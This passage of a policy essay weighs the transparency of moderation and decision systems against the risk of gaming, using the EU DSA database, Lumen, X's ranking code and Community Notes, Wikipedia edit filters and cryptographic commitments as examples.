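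Platforms could use the free text to make up for vague categories, but they seldom do. Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms and checked each for answers to ten questions, which a reader would need in order to understand and challenge the decision. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. None gave enough information for a reader to work through the decision again. One platform had filled the compulsory field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted that it did not know when the content had appeared and had entered the date of the decision instead so that it could upload the statement. The sample is tiny, 23 of the 25 statements come from a single day, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

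A statement that vague is also useless to a cheat. This is the main reason the database seems safe to publish, but the platforms are also vague about rules that would be harmless to disclose. The one statement that Brandes found fully explained under both readings was about a browser extension, removed for requesting two named permissions that it did not use. An honest developer can learn from this what to fix, while a malicious one learns that the store checks for unused permissions but still has to give them up to pass, which limits what the extension can do. By Cofone and Strandburg's test, publishing such a reason carries little risk, because developers can satisfy the rule only by serving its purpose.

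By contrast, if a platform wrote that it had suspended an account for posting twenty links within three days of joining, spammers would wait until the fourth day. That behavior is only a loose proxy for spam, and spammers can easily change it. A platform could reasonably keep that reason short and still explain the decision about the browser extension in full. Article 17 leaves room for this because it requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but nobody has set a standard for what that means.

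### Who could misuse the database

Trujillo and colleagues describe no case of anyone using the database to evade moderation. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because they were checking data quality, not looking for misuse. The database also would not show successful evasion, since a platform files no statement about a post it fails to notice.

The dates are probably the most useful part for a rule-breaker. A seller of counterfeit watches could compare how long each platform takes to remove prohibited products and advertise on the slowest. At Pinterest, the median time between content appearing and the decision to restrict it was 372 days. But the figure has limited value to the seller, because it covers only content that the platform eventually restricted, and the seller could learn much the same by posting a few adverts and waiting. Regulators and the public have no such easy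 way to find out which platforms are slow.

Platforms have a better opportunity to game the database than their users do. A platform that wants to look careful can label its decisions "partially automated", and outsiders will struggle to contradict it because they cannot see the content. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues in which some of the 100 practitioners described coworkers adjusting or falsifying records kept for accountability. The comparison of the eight platforms does not show that any of them did so deliberately. Trujillo and colleagues mostly blame unclear definitions and poor coordination inside the companies, and they recommend automatic checks on the periodic reports before publication. These checks would catch a wrong language code but not a false label.

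### Lumen, where the records contain the links

Lumen, an older database at Harvard University, shows what outsiders can do when a record identifies the material. It began around 2001 as the Chilling Effects Clearinghouse, after an American copyright law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, gave websites a strong reason to remove anything a rights holder complained about. Companies voluntarily send Lumen copies of the removal requests they receive. Google, for example, generally passes on the requester's name, the explanation and the web addresses they want removed. By December 2019 Lumen held about 12 million notices covering some 4.5 billion addresses, according to the *Written Statement of Adam Holland and Christopher Bavitz* (2019), which the project's manager and its principal investigator gave to the European Commission.

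These are records of requests, so they don't necessarily show what the company decided. But a reader who has the address can often open the page and judge whether the complaint was justified. Holland and Bavitz list several studies that checked requests this way. The law professor Eugene Volokh looked at about 700 American court orders in Lumen and found evidence of fraud or false statements in more than 120 of them. Another study classified about 10,000 requests to Google concerning Israeli websites. Only 34% of those that invoked the copyright law raised a copyright issue, and the rest were about matters such as libel and privacy.

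Journalists have used the links too. The Berkman Klein Center's *Lumen database enables Wall Street Journal investigation* (2020) describes how the newspaper found false copyright claims in requests to Google. In 2021 the journalist Aroon Deep used Lumen to reveal that India's government had asked for the removal of hundreds of tweets criticising its handling of Covid-19, according to Harvard Law School's *Shine on*. A similar case in Europe might not appear in the EU database, because Article 17 does not apply when an authority formally orders a platform to act against illegal content.

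The links also cause Lumen's main problem. When Google removes a pirate site from its search results, the site stays online, and a public notice with its address tells people where to find it. According to Hacking But Legal's *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations*, Lumen's manager, Adam Holland, acknowledged concerns to the news site TorrentFreak that people were using the database as a directory of infringing links. Other notices can cause more personal harm, since a link in a complaint about intimate images can lead straight to the images.

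Lumen has restricted access in stages. In 2015 it asked search engines not to index individual notices. From May 2019 it showed ordinary visitors only the domain of each web address, such as example.com, and gave full addresses to researchers, journalists and policymakers who applied for credentials. Holland and Bavitz acknowledge that these changes caused "consternation" among users. In February Lumen announced further limits for people who were not logged in (Lumen, 2020). It now lets members of the public see one full notice per email address every 24 hours, and it may show web addresses on sites known for intimate images or defamation only to its affiliated researchers.

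The daily limit is poorly suited to preventing piracy, because a single notice can list thousands of web addresses. In a run of almost 55,000 notices, the British Phonographic Industry, a trade body for record companies, asked Google to remove 100 million addresses, or more than 1,800 per notice. Somebody looking for free music might therefore need only one notice. A journalist with one email address would need 27 years to check 10,000 notices from a suspicious sender. The limit does make it hard to copy the whole database into a searchable directory, but it obstructs honest bulk users at least as much, so they depend on getting credentials.

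Lumen decides who gets them. In February 2026 it refused the journalist behind Hacking But Legal, who wanted to study one prolific sender of takedown notices and publish the results. Lumen replied that the plans did "not align with Lumen's current goals and mission", and it did not answer a request to explain. This is the journalist's account, and Lumen may have had a good reason. But its terms allow it to refuse anyone for any reason and describe no appeal. A refusal benefits the person who sent the suspicious notices, and the public cannot know how many requests Lumen has refused.

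## X's published ranking code and Community Notes data

X filed some of the least reliable records in the EU database. However, it is also the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It has released the code piecemeal and left out important parts. X is much more open about Community Notes, the short corrections users write for misleading posts. It publishes the program, the threshold and the ratings, so anyone can recalculate which notes should appear.

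### Mass blocking on Twitter

X, then named Twitter, released part of the code behind its "For You" feed on 31 March 2023. Fortune (2023) described how the program gathered posts from several sources, scored them with a machine-learning model and sorted them. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing judged the code authentic but "highly redacted" and incomplete.

The release still showed that a reply that drew a response from the original author counted the same as 75 retweets, and that the program multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that this did not mean two to four times as many readers, because a post's reach also depends on how people react once they see it. Only Twitter could have measured how much the multiplier changed a post's reach.

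On 1 April an Argentine developer reported on GitHub, the site that hosted the code, that the code allowed "coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse". The program gave accounts a reputation score, which fell when people unfollowed, muted, blocked or reported them. A group could therefore agree to block somebody and reduce how many people saw that person's posts. Unlike a benefit cheat, who games a rule for his own gain, such a group would be gaming the score to harm someone else, who could do little about it.

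The Mitre Corporation, a nonprofit that catalogues software flaws, gave the problem an entry, CVE-2023-29218. Mitre would not reveal who had submitted the entry, according to CyberScoop's *Twitter’s recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds* (2023). The US government's National Vulnerability Database classes the flaw as a denial of service, which usually means knocking a computer system offline. According to the entry, attackers exploited the flaw "in March and April 2023". In June, a note was added that Twitter disputed it. Twitter's position was that letting users block and report, and letting this affect ranking, was "a conscious design decision".

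That reply is only half convincing. A feed that ignored blocks would keep promoting spammers whom thousands of people had independently blocked. But a program can count blocks without treating a hundred coordinated ones as a hundred separate opinions. One user suggested to Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, that only blocks and reports from accounts with a blue check should count. Attackers would then have to pay for a subscription for each extra account, but Twitter would also ignore complaints from everyone who doesn't pay.

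Publication probably exposed this abuse rather than causing it. The code was public for only one day of March, so any attacks earlier that month came before its release. The user who made the suggestion to Musk said botnets and activists were already "crushing accounts" this way. Social Media Today reported that lists of people to block had long circulated on the site.

The evidence is weak, though. The NVD entry gives no details of the attacks, and the user's complaint was only an assertion. Publication may also have encouraged imitators by confirming that mass blocking worked. Settling the question would require counting coordinated blocks before and after 31 March, and only Twitter had the data.

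Musk had predicted that people would find embarrassing mistakes in the code. He hoped to follow Linux, the open-source operating system whose users find and fix flaws. Twitter's users found a flaw within a day but could not fix it. The company called the flaw intentional and, according to Social Media Today, never updated the public code, despite Musk's promise.

### What X released and withheld in 2026

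X published a new version of its ranking code on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised to publish another every four weeks, according to PPC Land. The new version uses a model based on Grok, a language model from Musk's company xAI, to predict how each viewer will react to each post. X published the names of the reactions but withheld their weights "for security reasons", although it had released such weights in 2023. The training data and final model were also missing, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*.

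An update on 15 May then added more than 18,000 lines, by the count in Bessi's *xAI* (2026). The project's description, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), advertised a runnable version of the prediction pipeline. But Roberg's *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* found that the surrounding code would not compile, partly because X had removed the file that set more than sixty values. Readers could see that the program had a weight for reports, but not how large that weight was.

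In July Musk promised to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that the live system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). On 13 August X released much more of the ranking system, including the weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights, and the main ones are as follows.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
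|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Many readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day. The program multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will react that way, not by the number of people who have. The average probability of a report is over a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report's weight has to be large to have any effect.

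Suppose the model estimates that a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 20,000 chance of reporting it. The predicted like adds 0.025 to the post's score, and the predicted report subtracts about 0.012. If the estimated chance of a report were ten times as high, it would subtract about 0.12, far more than the like adds.

X also explained why mass reporting should not work. A report mainly affects what the program recommends to people who behave like the person who made it, and it counts only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore achieve little. This explanation answers the 2023 complaint far better than Twitter did at the time, but it is X's own account of its system. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, says that some academics reportedly saw the code before its release, but seeing the code would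 not by itself confirm that X runs it.

The August release still left out the larger model that X uses, including only a small demonstration model. According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, X had also replaced several severity cut-offs with the dummy value 9.99. *Excluded to reduce gameability*, a blog post by Onyx Digital Intelligence, describes a system for catching coordinated spam in replies, in which a language model picks out suspicious replies and fixed rules then confirm or reject its choices. X published the rules but not the language model's instructions, which were left out to make the system harder to game, according to a comment in the code.

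X seems to have chosen sensibly which rules to publish. One published rule exempts replies to people with fewer than 1,000 followers, but a spammer can use that exemption only by posting where few people will read it. Similarly, a French benefit cheat can lower his risk score by claiming less money. Another rule exempts accounts with X's grey badge for governments and their officials. Spammers cannot easily get this badge, and the public has good reason to know that officials get special treatment.

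The instructions are different because a spammer who had them could give them to a similar language model and rewrite his messages until they passed. But without them, outsiders cannot check whether X's model mistakes, say, a protest campaign for spam. Publishing test results on a sample of real replies would help outsiders check this and would be much less useful to spammers. X had no legal duty to publish the instructions. As the blog post notes, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendations in plain language, but not to publish code or prompts.

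X also began testing a page called Under the Hood, where some users can download a summary of the labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month. According to Social Media Today, X is offering it to a random group of accounts that are at least a year old. Honest users can find out if X has classed their posts as spam, and then complain. Spammers could also use the page to test their messages, but the age requirement and random selection make this hard to do with new accounts.

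### Advice on how to please the algorithm

Every release in 2026 prompted a lot of advice on how to do well in X's ranking. In January, a post saying that X would reward "people who conversate" got more than 350,000 views. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had published. After the May release, *x-algo* turned the code into a "growth toolkit" that scores and improves draft posts, even though X had not yet published the weights. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) advised musicians on video, replies and the supposed penalty for links. The published weights include a small positive weight of 0.2 for clicking on an outside link, so any penalty must come from another part of the system.

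This is good evidence that people try to exploit published code, but not that they succeed. Even with the August weights, a musician does not know which posts the model will predict viewers are likely to copy links to, because the model is unpublished. Much of the advice isn't gaming, such as replying to fans, who may enjoy the conversation. But a musician who asks fans to copy a link they don't intend to send to anyone is trying to inflate a measure of interest.

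X's partial releases therefore gave marketers plenty to discuss but left researchers without what they needed for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, complained to Engadget in early 2026 that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model.

### How a Community Note gets published

Researchers have had no such difficulty with Community Notes. Contributors propose a note, usually a sentence or two with a source, and others rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp publish any note it liked.

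Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula at the core of the system. It predicts the rating that rater u will give to note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a global average, and iᵤ is the rater's intercept, which measures how generously that person tends to rate. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which typically corresponds to political orientation. If both are on the same side, the product of the factors is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The note's intercept, iₙ, measures the support that remains after accounting for the other terms.

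The program receives no information about anyone's politics. It estimates all the values together from the ratings, by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings plus a penalty for large values. To appear on X, a note needs an intercept above about 0.40 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

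In an invented example, two equally large groups of raters have viewpoint factors of −0.5 and +0.5. The sum of μ and the rater's intercept is 0.3 for every rater.

| Ratings | Note's intercept | Note's viewpoint factor | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups rate it helpful | 0.70 | 0 | Yes |
| The + group rates it helpful, the − group not helpful | 0.20 | 1.00 | No |
| Only the + group rates it, all helpful | 0.31 | 0.78 | No |

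The last row shows why a large one-sided crowd does not succeed. Its ratings fit any pair of values for which iₙ + 0.5fₙ = 0.7, including an intercept of 0.7 with no political slant. The program chooses the pair with the smallest penalty. If the penalty weights the square of the intercept five times as heavily as the square of the viewpoint factor, that pair is an intercept of 0.31 and a viewpoint factor of 0.78. The program then attributes most of the support to shared politics, and more ratings from the same group would not change that.

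X publishes the program that decides which Community Notes appear, and it releases the ratings after 48 hours. By late January 2025 the data contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, and 7.9% of the notes had the status needed to appear. Anyone can download the data, run the program and check X's results. The program also estimates each rater's viewpoint, so anyone who managed to match a rating history to a person would probably learn that person's politics.

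### Fewer than ten ratings

A program that infers people's viewpoints from their ratings can be wrong about people who rate dishonestly. Selvam and colleagues studied how far a small coordinated group could exploit this by posing as people who disagree. Using the public code and data offline, they calculated how many extra ratings would lift recent notes above the 0.40 cut-off. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

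| Note's intercept before the attack | With viewpoints that simulated attackers achieved | With the widest range of viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all below the cut-off) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline finding is that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could cross the cut-off. This figure assumes that attackers could imitate raters with more extreme views than the simulated accounts managed to, so 7.0% is better supported. "Lower-quality" means only that a note's intercept was below the median, so some of these notes may be accurate but had not yet won broad support. The notes that raters had most clearly rejected, with intercepts below −0.05, were safe from an attack of this size.

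The researchers tested only the core formula, so neither figure is an estimate of how many false notes somebody could get published on X today. X has other defences, such as looking for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together and checking whether a note's result depends on its most active raters. These checks are more likely to catch a group that attacks many notes than one that attacks a single note. Once a note appears, it also attracts new ratings, which may remove it. However, the researchers used an approximate method to find the most effective ratings, so a real attacker might need fewer of them.

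They also found that when a note's existing raters are bunched on one side, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on that side can raise the note's score. This could affect people who rate honestly.

The researchers disclose that four of the seven work on Community Notes at xAI and that the lead author, from Stanford University, is a former intern there. xAI had an interest in showing that the system was sound and that publishing its data had been worthwhile, so their report of a serious weakness is more credible. Their praise for openness and for X's repair deserves more caution.

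### A repair that does not depend on secrecy

X introduced the fix before the paper came out. People can rate any note they come across, but X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, and a group targeting a note cannot choose whom X asks. The program now calculates a second score from the requested ratings alone and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note under the core formula costs about $30, nearly all of it for accounts with verified phone numbers. If only 1% of accounts could influence a given note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many, costing roughly $3,000. This increase is calculated, not observed in real attacks. X also published the code for this fix, which should do little harm because knowing about the sample does not help an attacker get accounts into it. Random review protects a benefit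 agency in much the same way.

Other fixes would have made Community Notes less useful. Raising the cut-off or waiting for more ratings would further delay notes, which are already slow to appear. According to Truong and colleagues, notes published up to January 2025 took 26 hours on average, by which time most of the misleading post's audience had probably seen it. Hiding the data would make an attack harder to plan, but would also prevent outsiders from checking the results.

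The 48-hour delay offers limited protection. It prevents an attacker from calculating a new note's current score, but the researchers could forecast the missing values from the notes' text with reasonable accuracy and at almost no cost.

### Raters who vote down good notes

Truong and colleagues, at Indiana University, examined the opposite danger, that X fails to show notes that deserve to appear. They simulated raters and notes with known qualities and ran X's program on the resulting ratings. When 2,000 unpolarised raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the program left out only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were spread as unevenly as they are on X, it consistently left out more than 40% of the helpful notes, even though every rater was honest. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

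They then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. The program normally removes people whose ratings often conflict with the consensus. Once about 12% of raters behaved this way all the time, they shifted the consensus and the program stopped removing them. Every published note was then unhelpful. When the bad raters targeted notes from only one side, they needed to make up between 5% and 20% of all raters to suppress those notes.

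These results depend on how realistic the simulated raters are, since nobody knows the true quality of real notes or how many people rate dishonestly. An attack on this scale would also be conspicuous. In the simulation, 12% of raters is about 1,290 people, compared with fewer than ten ratings for a single note in the Stanford and X study. But partisans who dislike the other side's notes could have a similar effect without coordinating.

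They would not need the published code either, because they can suppress a helpful note just by marking it as unhelpful. Secrecy would therefore give X little protection against them, and it would mainly have prevented Truong and colleagues from finding out how much damage such raters can do.

Public data is more useful to someone who wants to promote a bad note, because it lets them estimate the viewpoints of notes and raters. But the ratings from an attack would also appear in that data, where outsiders could look for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously. Neither study reports that anyone has carried out such an attack on X. A benefit agency that publishes its formula but keeps claimants' files private cannot get this kind of help from outsiders.

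The Indiana study is better evidence for openness than the work of Selvam and colleagues. They credit the open data with making their work possible, but X's staff could have studied the ratings without publishing them and could have invited Stanford in privately. The Indiana researchers did not work for X. They ran its public program and modelled their invented ratings on the real ones. They used X's version because Meta and TikTok, which have adopted the same core algorithm, gave them no access to theirs. Anyone who learns about a weakness from X's code can try to exploit it on those platforms too, and outsiders cannot tell whether either company has fixed it.

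## Ways to publish part of the record

A benefit agency cannot put its claimants' files online as X does with its raters' votes, and it may have good reason to hide part of its rule, but it can still publish a good deal. Some methods of doing so protect the people in the records, and others protect the rule. An agency that confuses the two might remove every name from its log and still reveal its threshold, or withhold figures that would not help anyone cheat.

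### Error rates by group

DWP seems to have withheld too much of its fairness analysis of the model for Universal Credit advances. It first kept the results to itself over concerns that they would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. It later released an analysis without the details for age groups and nationalities, and officials again gave gaming as the reason, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. But in July 2025 DWP published an assessment that compared UK and non-UK nationals, which suggests that the earlier fear was not well founded.

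A claimant cannot change her age or nationality in response to published results, but a gang with stolen identities can choose which ones to use. Publishing how often the model flags each age group would therefore help such a gang a little. The share of each group's flagged requests that turn out to be genuine is safer to publish, because it doesn't by itself reveal the group's chance of being flagged.

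Such figures can show outsiders that something is wrong but not why. The researchers who found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often needed confidential returns to trace the gap to what the agency was trying to find. The figures are also only as good as the operator's knowledge of the right answers, so the operator needs to review some cases at random to find the fraud that its model misses. These reviews delay a few honest claimants but do not reduce accountability.

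### Coarser, noisier or later

Publishing less precise values hides people's identities better than it hides the system's rules. Replacing the date of a claim with the month makes it much harder for a neighbour to find the claimant's record, but rounding amounts to the nearest £1,000 barely hides a threshold. An operator can also describe its system less precisely, for example by listing "data from other public bodies" instead of naming each database. This tells a fraudster less about what the system checks, but outsiders can no longer check whether the operator may lawfully use a particular database.

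Differential privacy is a more precise way to protect people. The operator adds enough random noise to each statistic that the published result would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Formally, for any two logs that differ by one record, the probability of any given result differs by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise.

For a simple count, the operator can add noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the published count is off by two on average, and by more than ten less than 1% of the time. This noise leaves a count of 140 refused claims useful, but not a count of three. The US Census Bureau used this method for the 2020 census.

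The method does almost nothing to hide a threshold, because a threshold affects thousands of claims and the method preserves patterns of that kind. Suppose the invented agency publishes noisy counts of the repair claims it reviewed in each £100 band, with about ten claims per band. The counts would jump from around zero to around ten just above £4,370, and an average error of two would not hide that jump.

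Differential privacy also makes accountability harder. The noise it adds distorts results most for small groups, where discrimination is already hard to detect. Each additional table reveals a little more about each person, so the operator has to limit the total disclosure, and a researcher who thinks of a good question after the limit is reached may not get an answer.

Delaying publication protects a rule only if the operator has replaced it by the time of release. X holds back its Community Notes ratings for 48 hours but keeps using the same formula, so the delay hides little. An agency that rewrites its fraud rule every two years could publish the old one in full if the new one is different enough. People the old rule treated badly would get their explanation late, as people in Rotterdam did.

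### Wikipedia's public and hidden filters

An operator with many separate rules can decide whether to publish each one. Medicare does this with its billing limits, and the English Wikipedia does it with edit filters, which check every change to an article before the site saves it. A filter can log an edit, tag it for others to look at, warn the editor or block the edit. One public filter, called "Shouting", looks for new users who add five or more capital letters in a row to an article.

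Wikipedia's developers originally planned to hide all the filters, but the community objected. Wikipedia's guideline is now to hide a filter "only where necessary", such as when a persistent vandal would read the filter to get around it. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) counted the filters as of January 2019.

| State of the filter | Public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 110 | 91 |
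| Switched off | 35 | 118 |
| Deleted | 216 | 384 |

Most of the public filters in use only tag edits, sometimes with a warning that suggests what to do instead, while most of the hidden ones block edits. This makes some sense because a newcomer who forgets to cite a source can learn from a public filter, but a vandal who keeps returning under new names would learn how to avoid it. However, it also means that filters that block edits generally get less outside scrutiny than those that only tag them.

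Wikipedia limits the damage by publishing the name and list of actions of every filter, even hidden ones, and by letting editors report when a filter wrongly blocks their changes. New filters start by only logging edits, so that their managers can see what they catch before letting them block any. In May 2019 there were 154 of these managers, all trusted volunteers, though some were no longer active.

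The managers don't always follow the guideline. Vaseva and Müller-Birn found that managers had hidden some filters against ordinary vandalism, such as "Common vandal phrases", although they usually made these public eventually. Managers often publish a hidden filter when they delete it, yet 384 of the deleted filters (64%) were still hidden. A manager might want to keep a filter in reserve in case the same vandal comes back, but that can hardly be the reason for all of them.

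The two researchers could not read the hidden filters either. They could see only the filters' names and actions, so they assumed that every hidden filter targeted vandalism, because the guideline says it should. Their count therefore cannot show how often managers hide filters that have some other purpose. It also provides no evidence on whether vandals evade public filters more often than hidden ones, which the arrangement depends on.

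This approach suits a list of separate rules. The rent agency could publish the question about a recent move and withhold the rule about shared phone numbers. The approach would be harder to apply to a model with hundreds of interacting features, where hiding one feature may make the others impossible to interpret.

### Proving that a hidden rule stayed the same

Publishing a rule does not prove that the operator uses it, and readers of X's code have had to trust that X runs what it published. Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose cryptographic tools that let an operator prove it applied one fixed rule to everybody, even if it keeps the rule secret.

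The simplest tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Suppose the rent agency wants to keep its points secret. On 1 March it saves the rule in a file, including the points for each of the four facts about a claim and the review score of 60. It adds a long random number, called the opening key, and puts the file and the key through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. It then prints the string in a newspaper. Nobody can recover the rule from the string, and the agency cannot find another rule that would produce the same string.

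The random number is essential because the rule is so simple. If all four weights and the review score are multiples of five up to 100, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible rules. Someone who knew the four questions could hash every possible rule on a laptop and see which one matched the published hash. Including a long, secret random number in the hash makes that search infeasible.

The agency sent the claimant to a caseworker in March, and in June she complains that officials invented the rule afterwards to justify the delay. The agency gives a court the file and the key, and the court repeats the calculation. If the result matches the string in the newspaper, the agency wrote the rule before her claim came in.

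The court still doesn't know whether the agency applied the rule to the claimant. To show that it did, the agency makes three commitments, which would work as follows in her case.

| Commitment | What is in the envelope | Who might get the key |
|---|---|---|
| A | The rule | A court or an inspector |
| B | Her inputs, including the rent of £850 | The claimant |
| C | The outcome, "send to caseworker" | The claimant |

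The agency then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement is that applying the rule in A to the inputs in B gives the outcome in C. With the key to B, the claimant can also check the inputs for errors, such as a rent of £580 typed as £850. The agency could use the same kind of proof to show that its rule has a particular property, such as not using nationality as an input.

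A public log of such proofs would not help a reader find the threshold, because the proofs hide the claim amounts. People would still learn the outcomes of their own claims, so a gang could keep filing test claims.

The proof also doesn't show whether the rule is good. If the rule added 40 points for a foreign-sounding surname, every proof would still check out, as long as the agency applied the rule to everyone. The inputs might also be false. The agency could leave awkward cases out of the log, unless claimants got a receipt for each commitment and checked that it was there. The proof can't cover a caseworker's judgement, because nobody can write that judgement as a formula and commit to it in advance.

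An operator might also lose the key or refuse to hand it over. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then punish the operator and assume the missing file would have counted against it. They accept that the methods can be too slow or expensive for some uses.

Random review needs a similar safeguard. An official who wants to harass somebody could rerun a one-in-fifty draw until it picks that person. This would take about 50 attempts and a fraction of a second, and the log would show an ordinary random review. To prevent this, the agency could number the day's claims, publish a commitment to the list, and only then use that evening's lottery numbers to choose which claims to check.

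*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further and describes a whole record-keeping system in which the public can audit secret data against secret rules, and the operator cannot back-date an entry. Both works are proposals. Few claimants could check such a proof themselves, so most would have to trust somebody who had. This is probably the main difficulty, more than the mathematics.

### Who should see the details

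An operator can instead show everything to a few people. Eli Talbert, a data scientist at the US Special Operations Command, argues for this in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*. "Audit transparency" gives regulators access to a system's design, data and results, while "operational transparency" shows the system's decision criteria to the people it makes decisions about. Talbert considers operational transparency risky when those people have strong incentives to beat the system, when they can work out how inputs affect decisions, and when there is a gap between what the system measures and what it is for. Credit scores meet all three conditions, and an industry now raises people's scores without making them more likely to repay.

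Where the conditions hold, regulators, auditors and vetted researchers would see the details in a secure setting, much as researchers already use confidential data in the US Census Bureau's research centres. The people judged would learn that an algorithm was involved and the general kinds of information it used, and they could challenge the result.

The three conditions predict well whether people will respond to a rule, but less well whether publishing it does harm. Almost every decision rule relies on proxies, so there is nearly always some gap between what it measures and what it is meant to measure. Italy's small firms met all three conditions and clustered at their thresholds, yet the best evidence is that they declared more in total than they would have under random audits.

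De Laat reaches a similar position, but he starts from the view that everything should be public and then makes exceptions. He would restrict training data to oversight bodies because it could leak. He would also restrict a model's proxies to those bodies for as long as they remain easy to manipulate, because people could evade them. He doesn't have this worry about simple rankings of hotels or restaurants, because a hotel that learns that cleanliness affects its ranking will clean its rooms.

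He also argues that if the public learned that a model treats membership of an ethnic group as a sign of fraud, people outside the group might become more suspicious of everyone in it. This stigma is a real harm but a weak reason for secrecy, because the people in that group have the most to gain from finding out.

De Laat would still give each person an explanation of their own decision, and he expects this to help cheats only slightly, which was a fair guess in 2017. Researchers have since proved that one exact explanation of the smallest change needed to reverse a decision can reveal an entire linear rule. An agency that wants to explain decisions and protect its rule would do better to name the features that counted and leave out the exact cut-offs.

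Cofone and Strandburg would require every operator to publish an error profile showing how often the system wrongly flags people and how often it wrongly passes them, overall and for each major group. Suppose random checks show that the rent agency's rule sends 4% of honest claimants born in Britain and 15% of those born abroad to a caseworker. The agency would then have to justify the difference. If it couldn't, it would have to disclose more, in stages, until somebody could see what was wrong.

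They argue that gaming matters less at that point, because an operator with such a lopsided rule will have to replace it anyway. An operator that cannot produce an error profile has failed a minimum standard, and regulators might ban it from using the system. Where nobody knows the right answers, the outcomes for each group would serve as weaker evidence. They accept that sometimes "a secret, gameable proxy is the social optimum" because a better one would cost too much.

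This rightly puts the burden on the operator, which has data the public lacks. But it relies on the operator to calculate its own error profile well. DWP checked its model against its own staff's refusals, so the check would have missed any error that the staff and the model shared.

The clearest disagreement is over whether to publish disparities between groups. Talbert would have operators report them only to regulators, while Cofone and Strandburg would publish them. I think the case for publishing is much stronger, because the figures are of little use to cheats, and regulators and inspectors have sometimes acted late or without success. The IRS rebuffed its own watchdog over its audit scores, and Sweden's benefits agency ran its model for more than a decade before the data protection authority intervened, some months after journalists published the disparities.

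Talbert anticipates the objection that regulators may fail to act, and replies that publishing the criteria merely passes enforcement to people who are not accountable for the results. Talbert instead proposes stronger regulators, along with independent auditors and better ways for individuals to challenge decisions. That may be right about weights and thresholds. But a legislature can require publication of error rates this year, while building a capable regulator takes much longer, and the published figures would help show whether the regulator was doing its job.

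Independence is also a problem, because an operator may be paying its auditor and an industry can capture the agency that oversees it. Cofone and Strandburg think that expert agencies are best suited to checking private firms, and that auditors could check either firms or government if someone monitors who funds them. Whoever does the checking needs to understand both statistics and the subject of the decisions, such as housing benefit, and few people do. Courts can do some of the checking by reading the secret material in private, as the British tribunal did with HMRC's report on R&D fraud, but only after someone has brought a case.

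### Where current rules draw the line

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers what departments can leave out of Britain's register of algorithmic tools. Under the policy, a department that worries about gaming should normally give a broader description rather than none, such as the type of data instead of the exact sources. If it leaves a field empty, the policy recommends writing "EXEMPT" and giving the reason. It should be unusual for a department to have nothing it can safely publish.

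Officials withhold whatever they would refuse to release if somebody requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. If they would neither confirm nor deny that the tool exists, they publish no record. Someone has to make a real request before they can appeal. Tom Elsbury did, and appealed successfully when HMRC would neither confirm nor deny holding information about its language models, but people are unlikely to request the record of a tool they have never heard of.

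The policy also requires departments to mark a tool as retired once they stop using it, but it does not require them to publish the details they had withheld. Adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

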